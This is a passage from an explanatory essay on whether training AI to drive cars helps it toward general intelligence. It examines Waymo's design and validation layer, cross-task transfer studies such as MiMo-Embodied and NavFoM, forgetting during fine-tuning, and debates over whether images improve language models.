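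Waymo's cars use a more elaborate dual system, which the company calls the Waymo Foundation Model. In the cyclist example, it would work roughly like this. A fast sensor encoder turns camera, lidar and radar readings into a list of objects, which gives the cyclist's position, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. The embeddings can carry details that no engineer listed, such as her glance. A slower vision-language model, trained using Gemini, interprets the scene as a whole, which matters more if a police officer is waving traffic around the van. A world decoder uses the output of both to predict what the cyclist and other road users will do, and to generate a map and possible paths for the car.

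Waymo trains the parts of its driving model together, so training on errors in the final path also adjusts the encoder. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted by Understanding AI, points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not a design: "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." The model therefore avoids much of the information loss of the old modular stacks, and engineers can still check the object list to see whether the encoder found a cyclist.

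The version in the car is a smaller, distilled model with the same structure, and a separate validation layer checks every path it proposes.

### Waymo's case against pure end-to-end systems

In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems were "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". He said that even the largest AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't reload the page after a mistake.

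His post on Waymo's blog from the same week gives the argument in more detail. He also rejects the old approach of using separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, calling it "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. Waymo prefers a few large models, but it objects to a single network that turns pixels into steering with nothing to check it. Waymo's validation layer tests each path against the limits of physics and against traffic law, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

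This resembles Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument. If the driving model proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 scenes and the validation layer misses one dangerous path in a hundred, the car follows such a path once in a million scenes, provided the failures are independent. It is unclear how close Waymo comes to independent failures. Waymo calls the layer independent, but the world decoder supplies some of the signals for validation. If the encoder misses the cyclist, the decoder may propose a path through her and also give the validation layer no sign that the path is dangerous. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026, so the layer evidently doesn't catch every bad path. The layer is also partly an AI system, so it may not be fully transparent either.

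Thirumalai gave no results, in the interview or the post, for the pure end-to-end systems that Waymo says it tried. Waymo has published EMMA's scores, but they measure predicted paths on recorded drives, not safety on the road. Waymo's low crash rates are for the whole service, including the lidar, maps and remote staff, so they don't isolate the validation layer's contribution. The company also has a commercial interest in the argument. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry and regulators to adopt favour a company with years of testing, and that the post sets a higher standard for its competitors to meet.

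Those competitors had already made their case before the post appeared. Understanding AI reports that Tesla and Wayve stress the simplicity of a single network and expect it to win in the end because of Sutton's bitter lesson. Wayve also argues that its network adapts more easily to new cities. Electrek expects Tesla's supporters to reply that Tesla will soon have a system that works anywhere and would then quickly overtake Waymo, but Electrek sees no clear evidence of this.

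The companies' designs may differ less than their arguments suggest. Understanding AI notes that without the fast sensor encoder, Waymo's model would look much like Tesla's and Wayve's. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", about which little is public. Any company can add a separate check to an end-to-end network, so Waymo's argument supports having a check more than it supports having modules. But a check on the planned path needs the positions of cyclists and other road users, and if it gets them from a list of objects, the system includes part of a modular stack.

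### What another system could reuse

Modular designs make reuse easy because engineers can remove one part and use it elsewhere. A module that receives a list of objects and returns their likely paths doesn't depend on which cameras produced the list. An engineer could put it in a delivery robot whose own perception system produces a list in the same format. The robot could then roughly predict how pedestrians and cyclists move, but it would gain nothing else. It would also inherit the list's gaps, such as the omission of people's glances.

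The features a driving network extracts from its sensors might be useful in other systems. For camera images, a driving company probably has little to offer that a general model lacks, since EMMA and Waymo's vision-language model got much of their visual knowledge from Gemini. It may have more to offer for lidar. Hwang and colleagues note that lidar and radar data are much scarcer than camera data, and that networks which process them generalise less well. A lidar encoder trained on a robotaxi fleet's recordings could therefore be valuable to other robots that use lidar. It would still need more training for close work, because perceiving a cup within arm's reach is quite different from perceiving a cyclist 20 metres away.

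World models could also be useful outside driving, since predicting how people move is important for any machine that works among them. Tesla says it already uses the same simulator for its cars and its humanoid robot. But the Waymo World Model got its broad knowledge from Genie 3, so a general AI laboratory would mainly gain what Waymo added, such as the link between video and lidar.

Planners are probably the hardest part to reuse. A car's planner outputs a path for a machine on four wheels, and much of Waymo's validation layer consists of traffic law. The methods behind the planner and the validation layer are easier to reuse. Vanhoucke's slides describe MotionLM, a Waymo model that predicts traffic by treating each path as a sentence and each small movement as a word. In that case, driving borrowed the method from language models. Having one system propose an action and another check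 it would work just as well for a kitchen robot, with different rules.

Engineers can't easily extract one ability from an end-to-end network, but they can fine-tune the whole network for another machine. Waymo's large teacher models are better candidates for this than the small models distilled from them to run in its cars, because distillation may lose anything a teacher learned that doesn't affect driving.

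Hwang and colleagues trained one EMMA network on planning together with other driving tasks and compared it with versions trained on one task each. Adding planning improved object detection by 5.6 per cent and lane mapping by 3.5 per cent, both well outside the margin of error. Adding the other tasks changed planning by 1.4 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.8, so it may not have helped. Learning where to drive thus seems to have taught the network something about what is on the road, perhaps because a driver's path depends on the objects and lanes nearby.

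All three tasks use the same street scenes, and Hwang and colleagues call EMMA a "generalist" in the sense that it does many driving tasks. They didn't report whether it was still as good as Gemini at anything else. EMMA writes paths as text, the same format Gemini uses for everything, so training it to drive changes the parameters it also uses to answer questions about a recipe or a photograph of a kitchen. That training could have made those answers better or worse.

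## Whether learning to drive improves other abilities

The most direct way to find out how learning to drive affects a model's other abilities is to test those abilities before and after driving training. Several studies include all or part of such a test. How encouraging their results look depends on which scores one compares.

### Zero-shot and joint transfer

Suppose *A* is driving and *B* is some other ability, such as finding the handle of a spoon in a photograph. Engineers can train a model on *A* only and see how its score on *B* changes without any practice at *B*. The change is called *zero-shot transfer*:

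score on *B* after training on *A* − starting score on *B*.

They can also train one copy of the model on *B* alone and another on *A* and *B* together. The difference between the copies is *joint transfer*:

score on *B* after training on *A* and *B* − score on *B* after training on *B* alone.

Zero-shot transfer can be negative even when transfer from training on both tasks is positive. Someone who knows a little Italian and then spends a year in Spain may find that Spanish words come out when she tries to speak Italian. If she had taken lessons in both languages, the Spanish might well have helped her Italian.

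Zero-shot transfer matters to a carmaker that takes a general model and trains it only to drive, because it measures what other abilities the model will lose. Joint transfer is more relevant to the claim that driving brings AGI closer, because a laboratory building a general model would add driving data to its other training data.

### Xiaomi's model for cars and robots

*MiMo-Embodied* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports enough scores to calculate both measures. Xiaomi, a Chinese company that makes phones and cars, trained one 7-billion-parameter vision-language model for both driving and household robots. It started from MiMo-VL, Xiaomi's general vision-language model.

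The evaluation used 12 driving benchmarks and 17 robot benchmarks, made up of questions about images and videos. The scores therefore measure how well the model understands a scene, not how well it controls a machine. Five of the robot benchmarks test *affordance*, meaning what an object or place allows a robot to do, for example by having the model mark where to grip a spoon or where a table has free space. Nine test spatial relations such as distance and direction, and three test planning, such as choosing the next step in kneading dough.

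| Training added to MiMo-VL | Affordance | Spatial | Planning | All robot tests | Driving tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Robot data | 58.9 | 61.0 | 44.6 | 57.4 | 32.3 |
| Driving data | 26.3 | 56.3 | 39.3 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Both, mixed together | 59.6 | 62.0 | 50.5 | 59.2 | 55.2 |
| Both, in four stages | 65.6 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 63.7 | 63.4 |

Training on driving data alone lowered the robot average from 47.7 to 44.5, a zero-shot transfer of −3.2 points. The loss came almost entirely from affordance, which fell from 38.7 to 26.3. The model may have lost the ability to mark points in an image, since its driving data required other kinds of answers. The spatial score rose by one point, but this may not be transfer to robots. One of the nine spatial benchmarks, MetaVQA, uses traffic scenes, and a nine-point gain on it would account for the whole increase.

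Adding driving data to robot data raised the average score on the robot tests from 57.4 to 59.2, a joint transfer of +1.8 points. Planning rose by 5.9 points, spatial relations by 1.0 and affordance by 0.7. Adding robot data to driving data lowered the driving score from 57.4 to 55.2, a joint transfer of −2.2 points.

The effects of mixing may be slightly better than these figures suggest. Hao and colleagues kept the amount of training roughly equal, so the mixed run presumably used less robot data than the robot-only run and less driving data than the driving-only run. If so, the robot score rose despite less robot data, and the driving score may have fallen because of less driving data rather than a conflict between the tasks. But they report one score per run, with no margin of error, and another run on the same data might have made a two-point difference larger or smaller.

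### The claim of strong positive transfer

Hao and colleagues conclude that driving and robotics "exhibit strong positive transfer". Their evidence is the bottom row of the table, where the final model scores 6.3 points higher than the robot-only model on robot tests and 6.0 points higher than the driving-only model on driving tests. These differences would be due to transfer between the two domains if the final model differed from the others only in being trained on both kinds of data.

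It also differs in how it learned. The four stages were:

1. general data and robot data;
2. the same again, with driving data added;
3. the same again, with examples that write out their reasoning;
4. reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to each question and training favours the better ones.

None of the models trained on a single domain went through the last two stages, which could have raised their scores too. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for choosing the right option, drawing a box in the right place and putting a point inside the right region. The affordance tests also involve placing points, so this stage trained the model directly on a skill they measure. A model trained on robot data alone might have reached 63.7 with the same reasoning examples and reinforcement learning.

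The clean comparison is therefore between the mixed run and the single-domain runs, which gives +1.8 and −2.2. The final model shows that one network can do both jobs well, but it gives only weak support to the claim that each job improves the other.

Xiaomi also compared its MiMo-Embodied model with Qwen2.5-VL, a general model from Alibaba, at predicting the paths of expert drivers. Both received the same further training on Xiaomi's recordings, and MiMo-Embodied did better, especially in turns and lane changes. Hao and colleagues attribute this to their embodied training. But MiMo-Embodied had also learned from other driving data and was built on a different general model, and either difference could explain its lead.

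### General visual tests

In an appendix to the Xiaomi report, Hao and colleagues gave MiMo-VL and the final model eight tests of general visual understanding, which bear more directly on general intelligence.

| Test | MiMo-VL | MiMo-Embodied |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with images) | 42.4 | 52.1 |
| MMMU-Pro, with the question inside the image | 36.0 | 45.8 |
| Mantis (questions about several images) | 81.6 | 81.1 |
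| AI2D (science diagrams) | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| V* (finding small details) | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| VLMs are Blind (simple geometric shapes) | 74.9 | 72.3 |
| PixmoCount (counting) | 73.4 | 77.5 |
| CountBench (counting) | 85.3 | 87.4 |

Six scores rose and two fell. Hao and colleagues infer that specialised training strengthened the model's general abilities, for instance because recognising objects in detail helps with counting.

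That may be true of counting, because the robot data included exercises in pointing at each object in turn. But the biggest gains, of almost ten points, came on university-level questions, which have little to do with driving or household tasks. The reasoning examples and the reinforcement learning are more likely causes. The MiMo-VL version they started from had, as its name indicates, been through supervised fine-tuning only, so it probably had room to improve in this way. The early stages of training also continued to include general data. Without scores for the driving-only model on these tests, nobody can tell whether driving data helped, hurt or made no difference. The results do show that a model can learn to answer driving questions without getting worse at most other visual tasks.

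### Robot dogs, drones and cars in one network

*Embodied Navigation Foundation Model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains from mixing tasks. Its model, NavFoM, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs eight points for a machine to move through. The same network guides robot dogs, wheeled robots, drones and cars. It predicts paths on a common scale, then converts them into metres using separate factors for indoor robots, drones and cars.

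Its training data included 8.02 million navigation samples and 4.76 million questions about images and videos. Only 681,000 of the navigation samples, about 8 per cent, came from driving. The rest included web videos and examples of following directions through a building, searching for an object and following a person.

To test whether the tasks help one another, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on one task's data and then added half or all of the data for the others. Success at finding objects rose from 10.3 to 45.2 per cent (a joint transfer of +34.9 points), and success at following a person through a crowd rose from 12.6 to 62.0 per cent (+49.4 points). They report that following directions and driving also improved.

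Most of the two large gains probably came from fixing a mismatch between training and testing. The search and tracking data came mainly from robots with one camera and covered a limited set of targets, while the tests used four cameras and described targets in free text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that data from the other tasks taught the network to handle four cameras and free-text descriptions. The single-task models lacked that data, so they were a weak baseline for comparison.

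Comparing NavFoM with a specialist tested under the conditions it was trained for gives a better idea of the benefit. With one camera, TrackVLA, an earlier model tuned for following people, succeeded in 57.6 per cent of the crowded trials, and NavFoM succeeded in 61.4 per cent. The models differ in other ways, but learning related tasks is a more believable explanation for a gain of about four points than for a gain of 49.

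NavFoM scored 84.3 on NAVSIM, a benchmark of simulated driving. The specialised systems it was compared with scored between 82.4 and 84.6 with cameras alone, and up to 88.1 with cameras and lidar. Human drivers score 94.8. NavFoM's breadth evidently did little harm to its driving, but it didn't put the model ahead of the best specialised systems.

Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version that left out only the driving data, so the driving data's contribution to search and tracking is unknown. Cars carry six or eight cameras, and their recordings may have helped the network learn to combine several views. But the network could have learned this from the indoor data, which included robots with many different camera arrangements.

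### Transfer between robot bodies

Robotics researchers have run the kind of removal test that NavFoM lacks. Their work on shared models goes back at least to Gato, which DeepMind presented in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). Gato was a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. This showed that one network can learn many tasks, but not that learning some of them improves the others. When DeepMind fine-tuned Gato on tasks it had not seen, its earlier training helped with some of them but not with an Atari boxing game, whose images looked unlike the rest of its data.

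A year later the Open X-Embodiment project pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot, most of them arms. Where individual laboratories had little data, a fairly small model trained on the pool succeeded about 50 per cent more often, on average, than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots. For robots with plenty of data, the small model did worse than one trained on that robot alone, and only a much larger model benefited from the pool. This fits the warning by Goldfeder and colleagues that tasks interfere with one another when a network has too little capacity for all of them.

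The project also tested a robot on skills that appeared only in recordings of a different robot. The large model succeeded about 27 per cent of the time without the pooled data and 76 per cent with it. When the researchers removed the recordings of that other robot and retrained the model, success fell to about 43 per cent. They could therefore estimate how much of the gain came from that source, an estimate that is missing for driving. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, ran a similar test in 2025 with π0.5, a model that tidies homes that were not in its training data. Removing the data from other types of robot made the model clearly worse.

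Transfer between robot arms is therefore well established, but limited. *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs* (Azevedo, Sabatini and colleagues, 2026) notes that robot models trained on many bodies cope better with a new body but generally still need some data from it. Two arms also have far more in common than an arm and a car. Both arms reach for objects and close a gripper, so a recording of one shows roughly what the other should do.

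Cars have more in common with robots that only need to travel from place to place. Zhang and colleagues ran NavFoM on humanoids, although its listed training data came from robot dogs, wheeled robots, drones, cars and web video. This was possible because the network only plans a path, and each robot's own software controls the movements needed to follow it. The result makes it more plausible that driving data could help Optimus walk across a factory.

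### From one car to another

A driving model can fail when only the car's cameras change. Azevedo and colleagues tested how well a model performs with a set of cameras it was not trained on (they call the set of cameras on a car its "embodiment"). They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5, a general vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, to output a path as text, as EMMA does.

KITScenes LongTail is a collection of unusual driving scenes. Human annotators scored several possible paths for each scene, and a model does well if it chooses a path close to one they rated highly. Training on Waymo's public recordings alone gave a score of 3.90 on the validation scenes, and adding two more datasets, recorded with different cameras, raised it to 5.13. Azevedo and colleagues also tried training the model to map the positions of nearby vehicles. This extra task raised the score from 3.90 to 4.64 when they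 used only Waymo's recordings, but lowered it from 5.13 to 4.84 when they used all three datasets. They interpret this as evidence that varied data and the mapping task teach partly the same thing, so a technique that helps with one dataset may not help with several.

On the separate test scenes, their model scored 4.62 after training on two collections, and 5.15 with the exercise. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more general model with no special training for the test, scored 4.61. A small model that has learned from other cars can therefore match or beat a leading general model at planning a path for an unfamiliar car. These results only show transfer within driving, though, and the same study found that performance fell sharply outside path planning.

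### What models forget when they learn to drive

Azevedo and colleagues also gave their models nuScenes-QA, a set of questions about street scenes with one-word answers.

| Training added to Qwen 3.5 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 29.2% |
| Paths from Waymo's recordings | 11.1% |
| Paths from two collections | 7.0% |
| Paths from two collections, plus nuScenes-QA questions | 60.2% |

Learning to plan paths made the model much worse at answering questions about traffic, even though driving data ought to help with that subject. Its zero-shot score fell by 18.1 points with one dataset and by 22.2 with two. The researchers had used LoRA partly to prevent such losses, since it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

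Researchers use the term *catastrophic forgetting* when training on new material degrades what a network could do before. The term may exaggerate the loss here. A score of 7 per cent is so low that the model may often have given the wrong kind of answer, such as a string of coordinates, while still recognising the cars and pedestrians. If so, it lost more of its ability to answer in the right form than of its knowledge, and a little further training would restore that ability. The 60.2 per cent in the last row is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because that model had trained on questions in the same format.

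The questions made up only about a tenth of the training samples, and adding them also improved the driving. The average error in the car's final predicted position had risen from 5.95 to 6.02 metres when the second collection of paths was added, and it fell to 5.85 metres once the questions were included. Some of that gain may have come from the extra street scenes rather than the language.

*AutoMoT* (2026) tests whether fine-tuning a vision-language model on driving questions makes it forget abilities unrelated to driving. One set of questions was about street scenes, and the other was about what would happen if the car acted differently. The model's answers improved slightly on the first set and a great deal on the second. The researchers then tried five general tests, including school science questions, charts and counting. The effect varied, scores fell substantially on some tests,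 and the researchers conclude that the training mainly harmed higher-level reasoning. Their own driving system avoids the problem by preserving the general model and letting a separate part, which chooses the car's actions, use the general model's internal features.

Ordinary driving benchmarks can miss such losses because, according to *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), their test scenes resemble their training scenes too closely to reveal what a model has forgotten. The paper introduces a benchmark of 900,000 questions about rare situations, drawn from 180,000 frames and 15 sources. It also presents forgetting as the reason one existing driving model overlooks some obstacles. That would be a serious loss, since knowledge of rare things is the main reason to put a general model in a car.

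None of this shows that driving data is especially harmful. Fine-tuning on any narrow material can cause forgetting, and a model trained only on tax forms might do just as badly on science questions. To show that driving data is worse, researchers would have to compare it with an equal amount of other narrow data. The MiMo-Embodied results offer only part of such a comparison. Training on robot data lowered the driving score by just 0.4 points, while training on driving data lowered the score on robot tests by 3.2. But the driving score was low to begin with, so the model had little driving ability to lose.

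### Mathematics, programming and language

If learning to drive made a chatbot better at mathematics or programming, that would be strong evidence that driving leads towards general intelligence. None of the studies in this section compares a model's mathematics, programming or text-only language skills with and without driving data. *AutoMoT* comes closest, with its school science questions, and its overall finding was a loss of reasoning ability.

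Li Auto's *ME-VLM* (2026) does test abilities unrelated to driving. Li Auto, another Chinese carmaker, built the model on Qwen 3.5 for robots, driving and office-style computer tasks. The larger of its two versions scored 72.9 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, 78.7 on graduate-level science questions and 82.8 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Li Auto concludes that the model has kept strong general reasoning, but it doesn't list scores for the version of Qwen it started from, so the model could have improved or got worse on these tests.

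Even a comparison with the original model wouldn't isolate the effect of driving data, because ME-VLM also learned from an expert model trained on computer tasks. Li Auto trained that expert by reinforcement learning, starting directly from the general model. It trained a second expert first on data about the physical world, including driving, and then by reinforcement learning. Li Auto kept the two apart because mixing such different goals can weaken both sets of abilities. The final model began as a copy of the physical expert and learned to imitate both. It wrote its own answers, and, as in DAgger, whichever expert suited the task showed how it would have continued them. If the physical training had damaged the model's mathematics, imitating the computer-task expert could have repaired it.

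Li Auto's driving results are also weaker evidence of transfer than they first appear, because the larger model was trained on open driving datasets. The company's report lists the results under "task transfer", and that model averaged 70.2 on five driving benchmarks, compared with about 66 for MiMo-Embodied. But this isn't zero-shot transfer, and Li Auto didn't train a version without the driving datasets.

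Li Auto tested MiMo-Embodied on following written directions through unfamiliar buildings, and it reached the goal on 2.7 per cent of routes in one benchmark and 3.8 per cent in another. ME-VLM, which had trained on this kind of task, reached it on 45.8 and 42.6 per cent. Some of MiMo-Embodied's failures may have come from the test's fixed list of permitted moves, which it had not practised. Even so, learning to answer questions about streets, rooms and spatial relations had not given it a usable ability to navigate.

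### An experiment that would settle it

A proper test would train several copies of one general model, changing only the data. Comparing driving recordings with ordinary video is a good start, but the experiment should also include robot data, because a robot maker would always have some.

| Copy | Training data |
|---|---|
| 1 | General |
| 2 | General + driving |
| 3 | General + other video |
| 4 | General + robot |
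| 5 | General + robot + driving |
| 6 | General + robot + other video |
| 7 | General + robot + driving, with the steering and pedal records removed |

Every copy would get the same amount of general data. The driving data and the other video would be equal in quantity and come with similar questions. Each copy would then go through the same reasoning and reinforcement-learning stages, which the Xiaomi comparison lacked. To limit forgetting, training would include general data throughout, as a developer of a general model would do anyway.

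The difference between copy 5's and copy 4's scores on robot tasks is the joint transfer from driving. Subtracting copy 6's score from copy 5's removes the effect of adding any extra video. If copy 5 scores higher than copy 6, driving recordings contain something that robots can use and other video lacks. Copy 7 would then show whether that something is the record of the driver's actions. That record is the best reason to think a fleet's data is special. For mathematics, programming and language, copies 2 and 3 are the ones to compare.

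Researchers should choose the tests before training starts and make them large. If two copies each answer about 60 per cent of *n* separate questions correctly, the margin of error on the difference between them, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ *n*).

A test needs about 18,000 questions to detect a difference of one percentage point. Giving both copies the same questions reduces that number, but a competition such as AIME, with 30 questions a year, is still far too small. Each copy also needs several training runs, because two runs on identical data can differ by about a point by chance. Robot tasks should include real gripping and lifting as well as questions about pictures.

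The training would take a moderate amount of computing. NavFoM, which is built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, took 4,032 hours of processor time on high-end chips. At that rate, training seven copies three times each would take about 85,000 hours, or three and a half days on a thousand chips, not counting the later stages. Xiaomi, Li Auto and Tesla all have the driving data and work on robots.

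However, the experiment would need to include two or three model sizes to show whether the effect of driving data grows, shrinks or reverses as models get larger. In the Open X-Embodiment project, pooling data hurt a small model and helped a large one on the same robots, so a negative result at 7 billion parameters might not hold for a model the size of Gemini.

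## Whether more kinds of input make a model more general

A chatbot that learns to accept images can attempt new tasks, such as reading a menu from a photograph. In that sense more kinds of input make a model more general, and sight and hearing count towards the score in some definitions of AGI. It is less clear whether learning from images also makes a model better at tasks it could already attempt, such as a logic puzzle written in words. If it does, a laboratory building a general model might want a car fleet's recordings even if it had no plans to build self-driving cars.

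### How images, sound and video enter a language model

A language model's layers process each text token as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. To accept images, the model needs embeddings of the same length that represent parts of a picture.

Most models get image tokens from a vision encoder, a separate network already trained to extract features from images. In the standard set-up of *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta, the encoder divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 16-by-16 grid and outputs one list of numbers for each of the 256 squares. A small network called a projector typically converts such lists to the length the language model uses. The model then processes the image tokens in the same sequence as the words around them.

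Some newer models omit the encoder. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that cuts each image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and uses a single layer to turn each square into an embedding. Each square contains 3,072 numbers, three colour values per pixel, and the language model itself has to learn what they represent.

Video usually enters a model as a series of still images. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used one frame per second, so a car at 25 miles an hour would move 11 metres between frames. Engineers often convert sound recordings into spectrograms, charts of how loud each pitch is at each moment. An audio encoder then turns short slices of the spectrogram into embeddings.

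### Adding vision late or training on everything together

Developers can add vision to a finished language model. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) first trained language models on text alone. They then froze the language model and a ready-made vision encoder, and trained only the projector that connects them, using a million captioned images. Finally, they fine-tuned the system on 3.5 million instruction examples, about 2 million of which included images. This method takes little compute because it reuses two networks that already work. The alternative is *native* multimodal training, in which developers train one network on text and images from the start.

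*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested how much it matters when images are added to training. Every model trained on a trillion tokens in total, but the researchers introduced images after 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of text. The later the images came, the worse the model did on most visual tests, including reading charts and judging where objects are. The extra text improved language scores a little, with almost no gain beyond 600 billion tokens. However, visual data made up half of the remaining training, so the model that got images last had only a fifth as much visual data as the one that got them first, which may explain some of the decline.

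A second experiment removed this problem by giving every model the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training at the end. The longer a model had trained on text alone, the less weight it gave to the image tokens, and the less active the part of the network reserved for images was. The researchers call this "vision laziness". They suggest that a strong language model can often guess the answer to a question about a picture from the wording, so training does little to make it use the picture. These measurements show how much the network uses the image, but not how many questions it gets wrong as a result.

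Having a separate encoder seems to matter less than when a model starts training on several kinds of input. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) compared models with and without a separate encoder, all trained from scratch, and found that they performed about equally well.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument that text is not enough. In its thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

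The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a catapult for throwing coconuts, praise is an adequate reply. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to use some sticks for defence. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't suggest anything useful.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on words can't learn meaning, however many words it gets. They allow that a system might learn some meaning if it were also trained on other things, such as pictures.

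The argument has turned out to be a poor prediction of what models can do. Bender and Koller showed that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered the islander's plea with nonsense. Today's models give sensible advice about bears, because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. A defender can reply that the models would still fail in situations nobody has described. Experiments can test that reply, but the claim about meaning is harder to test because it doesn't specify which tasks a model that doesn't grasp meaning must fail.

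### LeCun's comparison of sight and text

LeCun's argument is about quantity. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying around 10 bytes a second. The child's eyes have therefore delivered

2,000,000 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

A large language model of the time was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes per token. By this count, the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the model.

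However, much of what the eyes deliver is repetitive, because a room looks almost the same from one moment to the next. Video compression gives a rough idea of how much. Uncompressed high-definition video is about 187 million bytes a second, but a streaming service can send it at roughly 0.6 million bytes a second without bothering most viewers. At the streaming rate, 16,000 hours is about 3.6 × 10¹³ bytes. Text is repetitive too, and ordinary software could shrink ten trillion tokens, or about 4 × 10¹³ letters and spaces, to around 10¹³ bytes. With both compressed, the child's advantage falls from more than 50 times to about four.

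Counting tokens reverses the result. At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, the child's 16,000 hours make about 15 billion tokens, roughly 700 times fewer than the language model had. This count understates the information in vision, because an image token holds more detail than a word and one frame a second misses most movement. But the result depends so much on the unit that the comparison can't establish which source a learner gets more from.

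LeCun accepts that vision is redundant and considers this an advantage, because a model that learns by predicting missing data needs data with predictable structure. That is true, but once a model has learned a pattern, further examples teach it less and less, so the ten-thousandth hour of looking at the same kitchen probably adds little.

People blind from birth are another problem for the argument, because they learn to speak, reason and do mathematics without any of this visual data. They do have touch, hearing and movement, so these abilities may require some experience of the physical world, but they don't require 10¹⁵ bytes of it through the eyes.

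The comparison between children and language models is more persuasive as an argument about efficiency. A child learns to talk from perhaps tens of millions of words, while a language model is trained on trillions. Children can also see what people are talking about, which could explain part of the difference, but so could what evolution built into the brain.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

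Text may already contain much of the structure that LeCun wants models to learn from vision. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis". *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it as the claim that images and text are projections of one underlying reality, and that models' internal representations converge on the structure of that reality as they grow and improve, whatever kind of data they learned from.

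To test this, researchers give a vision model a set of photographs and a language model the matching captions. For each photograph, they find, say, the 20 others that the vision model represents most similarly, and they do the same for the captions with the language model. If a lighthouse has mostly the same neighbours in both models, such as harbours and cliffs, the models relate lighthouses to other things in similar ways. The score is the average share of neighbours that match. Huh and colleagues found that better language models scored higher, but the best reached only about 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. They left open whether 0.16 showed strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

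Later studies found more support. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision models and language models agree on fine distinctions of meaning that also match people's judgements. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) goes beyond similarity scores by changing a model's output. For each word, the researchers found the direction in a model's internal space that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then found a single rotation that roughly lined up one model's directions with another's, even for words they hadn't used to fit it. Finally, they rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to a vision-language model's internal representation of one region of an image. The vision-language model then named a different object in that region.

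A measurement error is very unlikely to produce that effect. But a vision-language model is also trained on text, so this match is less surprising than a match with a model trained only on images.

Critics doubt that the agreement between models reflects reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a study by Gröger and colleagues suggesting that some of it may be chance, since larger models offer more room for accidental correlations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another and found that they agree mainly in how they process their input, and most strongly on hard problems where their reasoning fails. On a scale where 1 means identical, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. Some similarity therefore comes from the networks' shared design rather than from anything they learned about the world.

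Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't settle whether images improve reasoning. A model trained on enough text might gain little from images, because it has already learned the structure it would learn from them. Or it might learn that structure much faster with images.

### Visual abilities learned from text

Han and colleagues tested how much text alone prepares a model for vision. They trained 16 language models of the same size, each on 30 billion tokens from a single kind of source, such as computer code, law or food writing. They then gave every model the same visual training. The models that did best on tests of counting, spatial relations and three-dimensional scenes had learned from text full of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic papers, or text full of visual description, such as writing about art and food. Because the visual training was identical, the text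 must have made the difference.

The two kinds of text seem to help in different ways. Adding more reasoning-heavy text steadily improved a model's later reasoning about images, while the benefit of visual description levelled off quickly. Perception, such as recognising what is in a picture, depended more on the vision encoder and visual fine-tuning. Han and colleagues also point to earlier work in which language models that had never received an image wrote programs that drew scenes. Other researchers used the drawings to train vision models, which then worked on real photographs.

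Text also helps with visual tasks when a model trains on both text and visual data from the start. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* kept the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text, and scores rose on every group of visual tests. The transfer from language to vision is therefore fairly well established.

### Text scores with and without images

Transfer from vision to language is much weaker. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data, then measured how well each predicted new text. On text like the training data, the model also trained on plain video did slightly better than the text-only model, and the one also trained on captioned images did worst. On less familiar text, all the mixed models did slightly worse than the text-only one.

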